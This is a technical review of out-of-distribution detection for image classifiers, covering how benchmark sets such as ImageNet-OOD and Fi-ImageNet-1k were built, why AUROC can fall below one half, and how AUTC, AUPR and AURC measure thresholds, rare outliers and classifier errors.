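NINCO's images come mostly from outside ImageNet, so a detector could still separate them from ImageNet images by differences between the sources. For *ImageNet-OOD*, Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023) took images from ImageNet-21K, whose makers collected photographs in the same way as for the 1,000 standard classes. ImageNet-21K takes its categories from WordNet, a database that arranges English words in a tree from general to specific. Leaving out the 1,000 known classes isn't enough, because other categories in the tree can contain the same objects. Yang and colleagues therefore removed classes in stages.

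1. Remove the known classes and everything above or below them in the tree. "Frozen dessert", for example, sits above the known class "ice cream" and contains pictures of it.
2. Remove everything under "organism". WordNet mixes biological groups with everyday ones and misses links between them, such as the one between "herbivore" and "cattle".
3. Remove classes that are new only at a fine level. A classifier that has learned to separate dogs from vehicles may in effect separate animals from vehicles, and then it is unclear whether a cat is something new.
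4. Inspect the remaining classes by eye and remove those that people can't tell from a known class. A viola looks like a violin, and nearly every picture of an aqualung shows a scuba diver.

After the tree-based exclusions in steps 1 and 2, 5,074 candidate classes remained, and checking each against all 1,000 known classes would have taken over five million comparisons. Limiting the comparisons to candidates that share a direct parent with a known class, as coffee makers and microwaves do, left 13,831 pairs. Choosing the classes took 20 hours, and a final review took another six. The resulting dataset has 31,807 images in 637 classes.

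The published list still contains a few classes, including astronaut, nurse and beekeeper, that the second step should have removed because WordNet places people under "organism". These classes are a small part of the set, but a photograph of a beekeeper may also show an apiary, which is one of the 1,000 known classes.

#### Newer detectors against the baseline

Yang and colleagues tested nine detectors on 13 convolutional networks trained on ImageNet. The table compares the average AUROCs on their new set with those on OpenImage-O, a hand-checked set from a different source.

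| Detector | OpenImage-O | ImageNet-OOD |
|---|---|---|
| Top softmax probability | 0.846 | 0.798 |
| Top logit | 0.879 | 0.805 |
| Energy | 0.876 | 0.799 |
| Max-Cosine | 0.858 | 0.807 |
| ViM | 0.889 | 0.798 |
| ASH | 0.901 | 0.795 |
| ReAct | 0.827 | 0.634 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.760 | 0.648 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.760 | 0.593 |

On OpenImage-O, ASH beats the top softmax probability by 0.055. On ImageNet-OOD it loses by 0.003, and the largest gain by any detector is 0.009. (The paper's text puts the largest gain at 0.007, but its own table has Max-Cosine slightly higher.)

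The paper's explanation is that the newer detectors respond strongly to covariate shift, and it includes some direct evidence. After a correctly classified photograph of an ostrich was zoomed in, a ResNet-50 still classified it as an ostrich with 98% confidence. ViM had scored the original photograph above 99% of the ImageNet-OOD images, but it scored the zoomed version above only 62% of them. The paper also tests the detectors on networks with random weights, which have learned nothing and so have no known classes. The AUROC on ImageNet-OOD was about 0.5, as it should be, but the detectors clearly separated blurred photographs from ordinary ones.

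This is good evidence that the gains on OpenImage-O came partly from its different source. The broader claim that newer detectors bring no practical benefit doesn't follow for other networks, because all 13 networks tested were convolutional and trained on ImageNet's 1,000 classes. Bitterwolf and colleagues found the largest gains over the top softmax probability in networks pretrained on ImageNet-21K. Their best combination of detector and network used the Mahalanobis score, which was one of the worst in the table. ImageNet-OOD also contains no animals, which require a detector to notice finer differences than kitchen appliances do.

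### Fi-ImageNet-1k

Rozumnyi and colleagues found OOD images in the ImageNet validation set. ImageNet's makers searched the web for each class name and asked people to confirm the results, and those people sometimes confirmed a photograph of something else. These images were collected in the same way as the ID images, so a detector is less likely to reject them because of their source.

Rozumnyi and colleagues started from ReImageNet, a 2026 project that relabelled all 50,000 ImageNet validation images and left 2,597 without a class. ReImageNet's annotators had marked 474 of these as showing no ImageNet class and the other 2,123 as uncertain. Rozumnyi and colleagues gave their own annotators five kinds of evidence for each image.

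- A description from GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model, which could name either a known class or something else.
- The results of a reverse image search.
- The original ImageNet label.
- The known classes that a model trained on images and text ranked closest to the image.
- The classes that ReImageNet's annotators had often substituted for the original label.

Two annotators judged each image independently. When they disagreed, a third joined them to review it. If the three couldn't agree, they recorded the image as ambiguous. An image counted as OOD only if the annotators could name what it showed.

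| ReImageNet's verdict | OOD | Shows a known class | Ambiguous | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No ImageNet class | 205 | 197 | 72 | 474 |
| Uncertain | 450 | 765 | 908 | 2,123 |
| Total | 655 | 962 | 980 | 2,597 |

ReImageNet's annotators were sure that 474 images showed no known class, but the review found a known class in 42% of them. Even careful people make many mistakes when they have to keep 1,000 classes in mind.

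The 655 OOD images cover 522 things, and 58% of the images show animals. Just over half show close relatives of the class they were labelled as, such as a black-footed cat labelled as a lynx. The other errors are stranger, such as a cloudy sky labelled as wool and a hexagonal pattern labelled as honeycomb. The benchmark's ID set is the 48,365 validation images that remain after removing these 655 and the 980 ambiguous ones.

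#### Results

For two of the networks, the table gives the lowest FPR@95 and the highest AUROC that any of the 21 detectors reached. The two values for a network can come from different detectors.

| OOD set | ResNet-50, FPR@95 | ResNet-50, AUROC | EVA02-L, FPR@95 | EVA02-L, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NINCO | 59.4% | 0.865 | 16.9% | 0.967 |
| ImageNet-OOD | 64.1% | 0.856 | 18.8% | 0.962 |
| ImageNet-1K-OOD | 63.7% | 0.757 | 48.2% | 0.833 |
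| Fi-ImageNet-1k | 80.2% | 0.742 | 65.0% | 0.842 |

Rozumnyi and colleagues describe their set as 3.8 times as challenging as NINCO, the ratio of 65.0% to 16.9%. For the ResNet-50 the ratio is only 1.4, because that network already does badly on NINCO. Which set looks harder also depends on the measure. EVA02-L accepts far more of Fi-ImageNet-1k than of ImageNet-1K-OOD, but its AUROC is slightly higher on Fi-ImageNet-1k. About a third of the images in ImageNet-1K-OOD also contain known objects.

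Larger networks with different training didn't solve the problem. Among 30 classifiers, the lowest FPR@95 was 64.4%, from DINOv3-7B, which has 6.7 billion parameters. Models that compare images with text did better when they had names for things outside the 1,000 classes. Their score is the share of an image's total similarity that goes to the known class names:

score = (similarity to known names) / (similarity to known names + similarity to other names).

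If an image's similarities add up to 3 for the known names and 1 for the others, its score is 0.75. The average FPR@95 over eight models depends heavily on which other names the list contains.

| Other names | Average FPR@95 |
|---|---|
| None (best ordinary score) | 77.8% |
| General words from WordNet | 74.6% |
| Look-alikes of each known class, proposed by GPT-5.4 | 58.6% |
| The correct names of the 655 images | 13.8% |

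The last list contains the answers, so nobody could use it in practice, but it shows that the models' features can separate most of these images, as the fur seals in NINCO also suggested. With the look-alikes, the best single model still accepted about 51%.

#### Are 655 images enough?

The FPR@95 threshold depends only on the ID set, so an FPR@95 of p measured on n independent OOD images has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n). For p = 0.65 and n = 655, the standard error is 1.9 percentage points. For EVA02-L, the gap between Fi-ImageNet-1k and the next hardest set is 16.8 points, about nine times this standard error.

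Rozumnyi and colleagues checked this by drawing 1,000 random subsets of 655 images from each of the 14 other OOD sets and recomputing the FPR@95 for eight networks. The average over the subsets was always within 0.13 points of the full set's value. The rankings of the 21 detectors on the subsets had average correlations of at least 0.95 with the full-set rankings.

A small set is therefore enough to show that the images are hard, but not to reliably identify the best detector, since the top two differ by less than three points on every network. The test also can't show whether these 655 images resemble the unfamiliar images a classifier would be given in practice.

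#### Images that had already fooled people

They probably don't, because every image in the set is there because it fooled a person. Suppose that 10% of the unfamiliar images in a web search closely resemble the named class, and that people wrongly confirm 40% of these close images and 1% of the others. The wrongly confirmed images then include close images amounting to 4% of the total and others amounting to 0.9%, so 82% of them are close. If a detector accepts 75% of the close images and 10% of the others, its FPR@95 is 16.5% on all the unfamiliar images and 63% on the ones that fooled people. The inputs are invented, but the example shows that selection alone could produce a gap as large as the one between NINCO and Fi-ImageNet-1k.

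On ImageNet-O, a set of images that fooled a ResNet-50, the best FPR@95 is 69.2% for a ResNet-50 and 18.0% for EVA02-L, so a better network removes most of the difficulty. EVA02-L improves much less on images that fooled people. The training labels may be part of the reason, since people confirmed the training photographs in the same way and networks have probably learned some of the same mistakes.

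Close relatives of known classes are only part of the explanation. When Rozumnyi and colleagues split the set, a standard score for image-and-text models accepted 83.1% of the close relatives and 75.6% of the rest. But they also required each image to have a definite name, which removed 980 ambiguous images that might have been harder still. An FPR@95 of 65% is best read as a result on cases near the limit of what people can tell apart. A user who expects blurred frames or entirely different scenes will learn more from other sets.

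### Errors in the ID set and earlier scores

Before 2026, benchmarks counted these 655 photographs as ID, so a detector lost points for rejecting them. They make up a share d = 1.3% of the validation set. If A is the AUROC for genuine ID images and B is the chance that one of the 655 outscores a benchmark's OOD image, the reported AUROC was

(1 − d)A + dB.

If A is 0.967, EVA02-L's value on NINCO, and B is 0.5, the reported AUROC would be 0.961, a loss of 0.006. Detectors accept most of the 655 images, so B is probably well above 0.5 and the loss smaller. Treating all 980 ambiguous images as OOD too would raise d to 3.3% and, with B still at 0.5, the loss to 0.015, but many of those images probably show a known class.

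Most other labelling errors affect the AUROC only if the researcher leaves out images that the classifier appears to get wrong. Rozumnyi and colleagues cite an estimate that about 6% of the validation labels are wrong, but a beagle labelled as a basset hound is still an ID image.

The FPR@95 is affected more, because it allows a detector to reject only 5% of the ID images, or 2,500 of the 50,000. A detector that correctly rejected all 655 would use more than a quarter of that allowance. It would then have to lower its threshold to accept 96.3% of the genuine ID images, which would also let in more OOD images. Current detectors reject only about a third of the 655, so the effect on them is much smaller. EVA02-L, for example, operates at roughly 95.4% instead of 95%. The effect would grow as detectors improved.

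## When AUROC falls below one half

An AUROC below 0.5 means the detector usually ranks OOD images as more familiar than ID images. At 0.1, a random OOD image gets a higher familiarity score than a random ID image about 90% of the time. Such a detector responds to some difference between the datasets, but in the wrong direction.

A value slightly below 0.5 may be due to chance. *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Ren, Liu and colleagues, 2019) reports 0.455 for one detector, but the standard error over ten training runs is 0.105, so the result is compatible with 0.5. A value far below 0.5 usually comes from a sign error, a score that measures the wrong property, or a test split in which familiar images are labeled OOD.

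### A sign error

Barbu and Mou score each image by its largest class output, which is usually high for ID images. The first version of their paper, however, labels ID images 0 and OOD images 1. Standard AUROC software computes the chance that a random image labeled 1 scores above a random image labeled 0. With these scores and labels, it would return 1 minus the intended value, so the CSNN's 0.908 for CIFAR-10 against SVHN would become 0.092. The published AUROCs are all well above 0.5, so Barbu and Mou must have reversed either the scores or the labels.

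A sign error is easy to spot in a full table because the easiest test sets get the lowest AUROCs. The CSNN digit classifier's results of 0.992, 0.998 and 1.000, for example, would become 0.008, 0.002 and 0.000. Multiplying the scores by −1 corrects the error, and the definition of the score is enough to justify the change. The FPR@95 needs recomputing from the corrected scores, because subtracting the old value from 1 doesn't give the right answer.

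### Higher likelihoods for unfamiliar images

A generative model learns a probability density over whole images, and the density it assigns to an image is called the likelihood. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, found that images unlike the training data can get a higher likelihood than the training data. Using likelihood as a detection score assumes that such images get a lower one.

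The table gives their averages for Glow, a model that converts images into simple random noise through reversible steps. The unit is bits per dimension, which is the negative base-2 logarithm of the likelihood, divided by the number of values in the image. A lower figure means a higher likelihood.

| Glow trained on | Its own test images | Unfamiliar images |
|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 2.958 | 1.833 (MNIST) |
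| CIFAR-10 | 3.464 | 2.389 (SVHN) |

The gap of 1.075 bits per value adds up to about 3,300 bits over the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image. A typical house-number image therefore gets a density about 2^3,300 times that of a typical CIFAR-10 test image.

Two other kinds of generative model showed the same reversal. Averaging five Glow models didn't remove it, and neither would stopping the training early. But the reversal occurs in only one direction, since a Glow model trained on SVHN doesn't give CIFAR-10 the higher likelihood.

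Nalisnick and colleagues compare the likelihoods in histograms, while later papers give AUROCs. Ren and colleagues used PixelCNN++, which predicts an image pixel by pixel, and got AUROCs of 0.095 for CIFAR-10 against SVHN and 0.089 for Fashion-MNIST against MNIST. *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models* (Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues, 2019) reports 0.083 for CIFAR-10 against SVHN with both Glow and PixelCNN++.

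#### Smaller variance, higher density

Even a perfect model can have an AUROC below one half. *Machine Learning* (2025) explains that typical training images have a likelihood below the maximum, so an unfamiliar image closer to the peak gets a higher likelihood than they do.

Suppose the ID data follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1 in every dimension, and the model has learned this distribution exactly. The OOD data have the same mean but a variance of 0.9. The model's density falls with distance from the centre, so of any two points, the one closer to the centre gets the higher score.

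- In two dimensions, the OOD point is closer slightly more than half the time, and the AUROC is 0.474.
- In 3,072 dimensions, the squared distance averages 3,072 for ID points and 2,765 for OOD points, with standard deviations of about 78 and 71. The groups barely overlap, and the AUROC is about 0.002.

SVHN and CIFAR-10 resemble this example. Nalisnick and colleagues found that their average pixel values are similar and that SVHN's variance is 11% to 21% lower, depending on the colour channel. For a restricted version of Glow, they approximate SVHN's average advantage in log-likelihood as

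(12.3α₁² + 6.5α₂² + 14.5α₃²) / 2σ².

The three numbers are CIFAR-10's variance minus SVHN's in each colour channel. The αs depend on the network's weights, and σ² is the variance of the noise that Glow maps images to. Because the αs are squared and the three numbers are positive, the formula predicts a reversal whatever the weights. It is a crude approximation that assumes the two datasets have equal means, but it also explains why the reversal disappears when the model is trained on SVHN and tested on CIFAR-10. In another test, moving all pixel values towards mid-grey, which reduces the variance, raised the likelihood of both datasets.

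#### Background pixels and the likelihood ratio

Ren and colleagues attribute the Fashion-MNIST reversal to the background. The log-likelihood in PixelCNN++ is a sum over pixels, and black background pixels lower it very little because, as *Shaken, and Stirred* (2022) notes, the model can predict them from their neighbours. Images of digits have more black background than images of clothes. Across images, the share of black pixels correlated with the log-likelihood at 0.85.

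Their correction uses a second model, trained on copies of the training images in which they replaced a random share of the pixel values, typically 10% to 20%. This damages the objects' shapes but preserves the background's general statistics. The detection score is the log-likelihood ratio, computed by subtracting the second model's log-likelihood from the main model's, which cancels the background's contribution.

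| Image | Background, both models | Object, main model | Object, second model | Log-likelihood, main model | Log-likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shirt (ID) | −100 | −900 | −1,100 | −1,000 | 200 |
| Digit (OOD) | −150 | −450 | −450 | −600 | 0 |

The digit has the higher log-likelihood, but the shirt has the higher ratio because only the main model was trained on undamaged images of clothes.

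With this correction, the AUROC rose from 0.089 to 0.994 on Fashion-MNIST against MNIST and from 0.095 to 0.930 on CIFAR-10 against SVHN. Ren and colleagues tuned the settings on other OOD images (notMNIST for the first pair and grey CIFAR-10 for the second), not on the test sets. But *Multiscale Score Matching for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2020) reports a failed attempt to reproduce the published results with the code Ren and colleagues provided.

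#### Correcting for complexity

Serrà and colleagues give the more general explanation that simple images get high likelihoods. They measured an image's complexity by how many bits a lossless compressor, such as PNG, needs to store it. For models trained on CIFAR-10, the correlation between complexity and log-likelihood was stronger than −0.9. When they simplified random noise by averaging it over larger and larger blocks, its likelihood rose at each step.

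The corrected score is the compressed size minus the model's code length, both in bits per dimension, so higher scores indicate in-distribution images. If the compressor uses 4.5 bits per dimension for a photograph and the model uses 3.5, the score is 1. For a house number, if the compressor uses 2.6 and the model 2.4, the score is 0.2, even though the model assigns the house number a higher likelihood. The table gives AUROCs for models trained on CIFAR-10.

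| OOD images | Glow, likelihood | Glow, corrected | PixelCNN++, likelihood | PixelCNN++, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-colour images | 0.024 | 1.000 | 0.006 | 1.000 |
| MNIST | 0.001 | 1.000 | 0.002 | 1.000 |
| SVHN | 0.083 | 0.950 | 0.083 | 0.929 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.582 | 0.736 | 0.526 | 0.535 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 0.663 | 0.716 | 0.642 | 0.589 |
| Traffic signs | 0.609 | 0.931 | 0.599 | 0.870 |
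| Random noise | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| CIFAR-10 test images | 0.564 | 0.618 | 0.506 | 0.514 |

The correction removes the reversals but helps much less with images as complex as CIFAR-10's. The last row is a control, where the AUROC should be 0.5. Serrà and colleagues used CIFAR-10's training images as the ID set, and the corrected Glow score partly separates them from CIFAR-10's test images. Some of Glow's corrected AUROC of 0.736 on CIFAR-100 therefore probably reflects overfitting to the training images. PixelCNN++ hardly has this problem, and its corrected AUROC on CIFAR-100 is only 0.535.

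*OOD Detection with immature Models* (2025) likewise describes the reversal as especially strong when the ID dataset is more complex than the OOD one. According to *Local Diagnostics of Continuous Normalizing Flow for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026), generative models still perform worse than classifier-based detectors because of this "likelihood paradox".

### A training class labelled as unknown

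A detector can also get a low AUROC for correctly recognising familiar images. In the July 2026 preprint *Decodable but Not Detectable*, Balachandran traced an AUROC of 0.326 to this cause. The classifier sorted scanned documents by type. The detector randomly switched off parts of the network, recorded how the network's internal features changed, and compared those changes with those for training documents.

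The test labelled memos as OOD, but memos were one of the classifier's training classes and were also in the detector's reference data. The detector scored memos as more typical than the held-out ID documents. After Balachandran deleted the memos and retrained the classifier, the AUROC on memos rose to 0.911. Two standard detectors also improved.

| Detector | Memos in training | Memos removed |
|---|---|---|
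| Response to switched-off parts | 0.326 | 0.911 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.555 | 0.937 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.634 | 0.924 |

#### A test for leaked classes

Retraining takes a lot of computation, so Balachandran proposes a check that uses features from the existing network instead. The check flags a test split as suspicious if both of these conditions hold.

1. A supervised reader, a simple linear classifier trained with the ID and OOD labels, separates the two groups with an AUROC of at least 0.95.
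2. The better of two unsupervised detectors, Mahalanobis and nearest neighbours, which see only ID data, has an AUROC below 0.65.

A network trained to distinguish memos from other documents should have features that separate them almost perfectly, but an unsupervised detector with memos in its reference data still scores them as familiar. A new class that is merely hard to detect should be harder for the supervised classifier too.

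Balachandran tested the rule on four networks trained on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100. The rule flagged 18 of 20 deliberate leaks and passed 31 of 32 clean cases. Twenty of the clean cases used the same network and OOD class as a leaked case, but left that class out of the detector's reference data. For one network, leaving out automobiles raised the better detector's AUROC on them from 0.251 to 0.990. The 52 cases share four networks, so they are far from independent.

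Both leaks that the rule missed were CIFAR-10's cat class, with AUROCs of about 0.76 and 0.78. Some misses are to be expected. Suppose a researcher fits one detector to ten classes of equal size, then labels each class in turn as OOD and the other nine as ID. Every pair of images from different classes counts twice, with the labels swapped, and the detector ranks it correctly once and wrongly once, so the ten AUROCs must average exactly 0.5. If typical classes fall below 0.5, unusual ones must rise above it, and the rule can miss a leak in an unusual class.

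Adding the supervised condition to the unsupervised cutoff changed none of the 52 verdicts. It mattered in a text experiment, where Mac hardware, a new topic, had an unsupervised AUROC of 0.57 but passed because the supervised reader reached only 0.91.

#### The audit of standard test pairs

Balachandran then applied the rule to 24 combinations of a CIFAR network and a standard OOD dataset. The rule flagged only one, a CIFAR-100 network tested on CIFAR-10, where the AUROC was 0.953 for the supervised reader and 0.635 for the better detector. This was a false alarm, because the pair is hard but contains no leak. Twelve of the 24 combinations were also clean cases in the earlier validation, which produced the same false alarm, so the audit adds 12 new results.

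The rule doesn't check for overlap in the OOD images. It passed STL-10 as an OOD set for CIFAR-10, although the two share nine of their ten classes. It is also unreliable on the leak that prompted it. With the network's ordinary features, it flagged the memos in only two of five training runs. The original detector's features expose that leak clearly, but in a follow-up on CIFAR-10 they produced false alarms on three of five matched clean classes.

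### Held-out classes that still look familiar

An AUROC can fall below 0.5 even when the OOD class is absent from training. *Testing the Test* (Ascárate, Lebrat and colleagues, 2026) held out each class of three ten-class datasets in turn and fitted three simple detectors to the other nine classes without labels, using either raw pixels or features from a generative model.

The leakage index measures how mixed the classes are. It is the share of images' nearest neighbours that belong to another class. With ten classes of equal size and no grouping by class, it would be about 0.90.

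| Dataset | Features | Leakage index | Held-out classes with AUROC below 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | Pixels | 0.24 | 3% |
| Fashion-MNIST | Generative model | 0.23 | 23% |
| CIFAR-10 | Pixels | 0.76 | 43% |
| CIFAR-10 | Generative model | 0.79 | 50% |
| Imagenette (from ImageNet) | Pixels | 0.78 | 43% |
| Imagenette (from ImageNet) | Generative model | 0.84 | 50% |

The averaging argument probably explains why the last four rates are close to half. If leaving out one class barely changes the detector, the ten AUROCs will average about 0.5, with some above and some below. The index separates Fashion-MNIST from the other datasets but doesn't predict finer differences, since its two Fashion-MNIST values are nearly equal while the reversal rates are 3% and 23%.

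Balachandran also tried this index on the 52 CIFAR cases, where it distinguished leaked from clean cases with an AUROC of only 0.52. This comparison is less informative than it looks because the index can't distinguish a leaked case from its matched clean case. The index depends on the test images and the network, not on the detector's reference data. It measures whether classes mix in feature space, and a leaked class can form a separate cluster even though it is in the reference data.

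### Why flipping the score is not a repair

Multiplying the scores by −1 would turn an AUROC of 0.083 into 0.917. A researcher who does this because the AUROC came out low has used the OOD labels to choose the detector's direction. A user who doesn't know what kind of unfamiliar image will arrive can't make that choice.

Choosing the direction separately for each test set guarantees an AUROC of at least 0.5 and can make a poor detector look good. Serrà and colleagues tested Glow's likelihood on 11 OOD sets and got an average AUROC of 0.385. Reversing the direction only for the five sets with results below 0.5 would raise the average to 0.818. But someone using the detector has to choose one direction for all images. Reversing it for every set would give an AUROC of 0.917 on SVHN, 0.418 on CIFAR-100 and 0 on random noise.

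Ascárate and colleagues make the same objection about held-out classes. If high scores indicate anomalies for some classes and low scores indicate them for others, the score has no consistent meaning for an unseen class.

In the memo example, flipping the score would raise the AUROC from 0.326 to 0.674 and hide the faulty split. It would also make the detector worse at detecting memos that are actually out of distribution, because the AUROC on memos removed from training would fall from 0.911 to 0.089.

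A researcher can choose the direction from the score's definition or from separate tuning images, as long as they fix it before the test. They could also decide in advance to reject images with either unusually high or unusually low likelihoods. That rule would catch many SVHN images but miss most CIFAR-100 photographs, whose likelihoods are similar to those of CIFAR-10.

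## What AUROC leaves out: thresholds, rare outliers and the classifier's own errors

Even a detector that ranks images in the right direction needs a threshold, which its user has to choose without seeing the OOD images that will arrive. The AUROC summarizes performance across all thresholds, so it doesn't help with this choice.

### The distance between scores

Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2023), in *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance*, simulated nine detectors in three groups, with AUROCs of 1, about 0.95 and about 0.85. Detectors in the same group had practically identical AUROCs, but their scores were spread out very differently. One detector with an AUROC of 1 left a wide gap between the scores of ID and OOD images. Another left such a narrow gap that a slightly misplaced threshold would have misclassified many images.

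To capture the difference, they propose the area under the threshold curve (AUTC).

1. Put the scores on a scale from 0 to 1.
2. Move the threshold from 0 to 1 and record two error rates, the share of ID images that the detector rejects and the share of OOD images that it accepts.
3. Plot each error rate against the threshold and average the areas under the two curves.

A detector that gives every ID image 1 and every OOD image 0 has an AUTC of 0, and an uninformative one has 0.5.

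The calculation reduces to two averages. An ID image that scores 0.9 fails only the thresholds above 0.9, which make up a tenth of the scale. The area under the first curve is therefore 1 minus the mean ID score. By the same reasoning, the area under the second is the mean OOD score, so

AUTC = (1 − mean ID score + mean OOD score) / 2.

If a detector's scores average 0.90 on ID images and 0.10 on OOD images, its AUTC is 0.10. If they average 0.52 and 0.48, the AUTC is 0.48, even if every ID image scores higher than every OOD image, so the AUROC is 1.

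But if the second detector's ID scores all lie above 0.50 and its OOD scores all lie below, a steep S-shaped function centred on 0.50 can move the ID scores close to 1 and the OOD scores close to 0. This lowers the AUTC almost to 0 without changing the ranking of the images. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues acknowledge that transforming the scores changes their measure. The transformation doesn't make the detector safer, because a new kind of OOD image that would have scored 0.51 would still be accepted as ID. The AUTC is therefore most useful when something else fixes the scale of the scores, such as software that always uses a threshold of 0.5.

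### One threshold for several datasets

Humblot-Renaux and colleagues also tested two real detectors, SNGP and ODIN, on CIFAR-10 classifiers. ODIN divides the logits by a constant and slightly alters the image before taking the top softmax probability. The researchers set the threshold in two ways.

- The ID threshold accepts 95% of the CIFAR-10 test images, so the share of OOD images it accepts is the FPR@95.
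- The tuned threshold uses CIFAR-100 as a separate OOD set. It sits where the share of CIFAR-10 images rejected equals the share of CIFAR-100 images accepted, which is 19.6% for ODIN and 16.2% for SNGP.

| Detector | OOD images | AUROC | AUTC | OOD accepted, ID threshold | OOD accepted, tuned threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ODIN | Tiny ImageNet | 0.991 | 0.336 | 4.3% | 0.5% |
| ODIN | LSUN | 0.979 | 0.352 | 11.4% | 1.9% |
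| ODIN | SVHN | 0.899 | 0.404 | 50.9% | 17.0% |
| SNGP | Tiny ImageNet | 0.974 | 0.264 | 14.1% | 3.2% |
| SNGP | LSUN | 0.991 | 0.161 | 5.0% | 0.9% |
| SNGP | SVHN | 0.991 | 0.183 | 5.0% | 0.8% |

With the tuned threshold, ODIN accepts a third as many SVHN images but rejects almost four times as many familiar images. On Tiny ImageNet, ODIN has the better AUROC and SNGP the better AUTC. At the ID threshold, ODIN accepts far fewer Tiny ImageNet images than SNGP does, which is consistent with its better AUROC.

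For each detector, the dataset with the highest AUTC was also the one where changing the threshold made the most difference. But the AUROC tracks the effect of the threshold more consistently. Across all six rows, a lower AUROC goes with a larger change in the share of OOD images accepted. The AUTC breaks this pattern on Tiny ImageNet, where it is worse for ODIN than for SNGP even though ODIN's share changes by only 3.8 percentage points and SNGP's by 10.9. Six results are very few, but they give no sign that the AUTC reveals any problem the AUROC misses.

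The advice to use one fixed threshold for every test set is sound, whether or not one accepts the AUTC. The usual FPR@95 already uses one threshold, but the version that fixes detection at 95% of OOD images needs a different threshold for each OOD dataset, which no user could set.

### When OOD images are rare

Suppose the ID and OOD scores both follow normal distributions with a standard deviation of 1. The difference between a random ID score and a random OOD score then has a standard deviation of √2. For an AUROC of 0.99, the two averages must be 2.33 × √2 = 3.29 apart. A threshold 1.645 below the ID average rejects 5% of ID images. It is also 1.645 above the OOD average, so it accepts 5% of OOD images, which is the FPR@95.

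If one image in 1,000 is OOD, a set of 100,000 images contains 100 OOD images and 99,900 ID images. The detector flags 95 of the OOD images and 4,995 of the ID images, so only 1.9% of the flagged images are OOD. Someone who checks the flagged images by hand will look at about 54 for each OOD image found.

This 1.9% is the precision when OOD images are the positives. The AUPR averages the precision over all levels of recall, the share of OOD images flagged. The table shows these measures for the same detector with three mixes of images.

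| Share of images that are OOD | AUROC | FPR@95 | Precision when flagging 5% of ID images | AUPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.99 | 5% | 95% | 0.99 |
| 1% | 0.99 | 5% | 16% | 0.77 |
| 0.1% | 0.99 | 5% | 1.9% | 0.51 |

Like the AUROC, the FPR@95 and the AUTC don't depend on the mix. The AUPR does, so a value from a benchmark with equal numbers of ID and OOD images doesn't apply to a user who rarely sees an OOD image. That user can calculate the precision from any point on the ROC curve. If p is the expected share of OOD images, r the share of OOD images flagged and f the share of ID images flagged, then

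precision = pr / (pr + (1 − p)f).

AUPR also depends on which class is treated as positive. If one image in 1,000 is OOD and the ID images are the positives, even an uninformative score has an AUPR of 0.999. *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift* (2026), a paper on predicting the failures of a robot-control model, reports AUPR alongside AUROC because AUPR is more sensitive to the rare positives.

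A stricter threshold helps. If the detector flags only 0.1% of ID images, it catches 58% of the OOD images, and 37% of the flagged images are OOD. FPR@95 doesn't describe this part of the ROC curve, which matters most when OOD images are rare and checking flagged images takes a lot of work.

### The classifier's own mistakes

A classifier can mislabel a photograph of a class it was trained on. A detector scores better on OOD benchmarks if it accepts such an image, but most users would want to reject it. Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, object that researchers usually justify OOD detection as a way to catch a classifier's errors but don't test whether it does. In their example, a classifier that sorts apes from bears is shown an ape of a breed missing from its training data. People may disagree about whether the image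 is OOD, but if the classifier labels it "ape", rejecting the image discards a correct answer.

Detecting OOD images can conflict badly with separating correct answers from everything else. Barbu and Mou's plain CNN misclassified 26.18% of the CIFAR-100 test images. Suppose a score ranked all of its correct answers first, then the OOD images, and then its mistakes. That score would separate correct answers from everything else perfectly, but its AUROC for OOD detection would be only 0.738, because every misclassified image would rank below every OOD image.

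#### Scoring mistakes and OOD images together

Jaeger and colleagues recommend the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC), an older measure from research on classifiers that may decline to answer.

1. Sort the images from most to least confident.
2. For each k from 1 to the number of images, find the error rate among the k most confident.
3. Average these error rates. Lower is better.

If the answers for four images in this order are right, right, wrong and right, the error rates are 0, 0, 1/3 and 1/4, and the AURC is 0.146. Moving the wrong answer to the end lowers the AURC to 0.0625, and correcting the answer lowers it to 0. The AURC therefore improves with either a better ranking or a more accurate classifier. For tied scores, *ShiftGuard* (2026) uses the error rate expected if the tied images were in random order, so the result doesn't depend on how the software lists them.

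An image of a new class always counts as an error, since none of the classifier's labels is right for it. When Jaeger and colleagues test on new classes, they first remove the in-distribution images that the classifier got wrong. Otherwise the result would mix detecting new classes with detecting ordinary mistakes.

Unlike the AUROC, the AURC depends on the share of OOD images in the test set. If that share is p and the classifier labels every other image correctly, even a perfect ranking has an AURC of about p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p). That is 0.153 when half the images are OOD and 0.005 when a tenth are. AURCs are therefore comparable only when they come from the same mix of images.

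#### The softmax baseline

Jaeger and colleagues compared scores from several research fields on six ID datasets, including wildlife photographs and tissue scans. They tested on ordinary test images, corrupted images, unseen varieties of known classes and new classes. No method from the literature beat the top softmax probability across this range. On everything except new classes, the top probability was best or nearly best, either from a single prediction or averaged over 50 predictions with random parts of the network switched off.

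The table compares it with the Mahalanobis score, using a vision transformer trained on CIFAR-100. The values are AURCs multiplied by 1,000.

| Test | Top softmax probability | Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 test images | 14.2 | 21.4 |
| Corrupted CIFAR-100 images | 69.0 | 83.4 |
| Unseen varieties of known classes | 70.0 | 158 |
| New classes from CIFAR-10 | 238 | 219 |
| New classes from Tiny ImageNet | 255 | 222 |
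| New classes from SVHN | 456 | 470 |

The Mahalanobis score is better on two of the three sets of new classes and worse on everything else. A user who expects mostly blurred images and new varieties of familiar things would do better with the softmax probability, though the Mahalanobis score could rank higher on an ordinary OOD benchmark.

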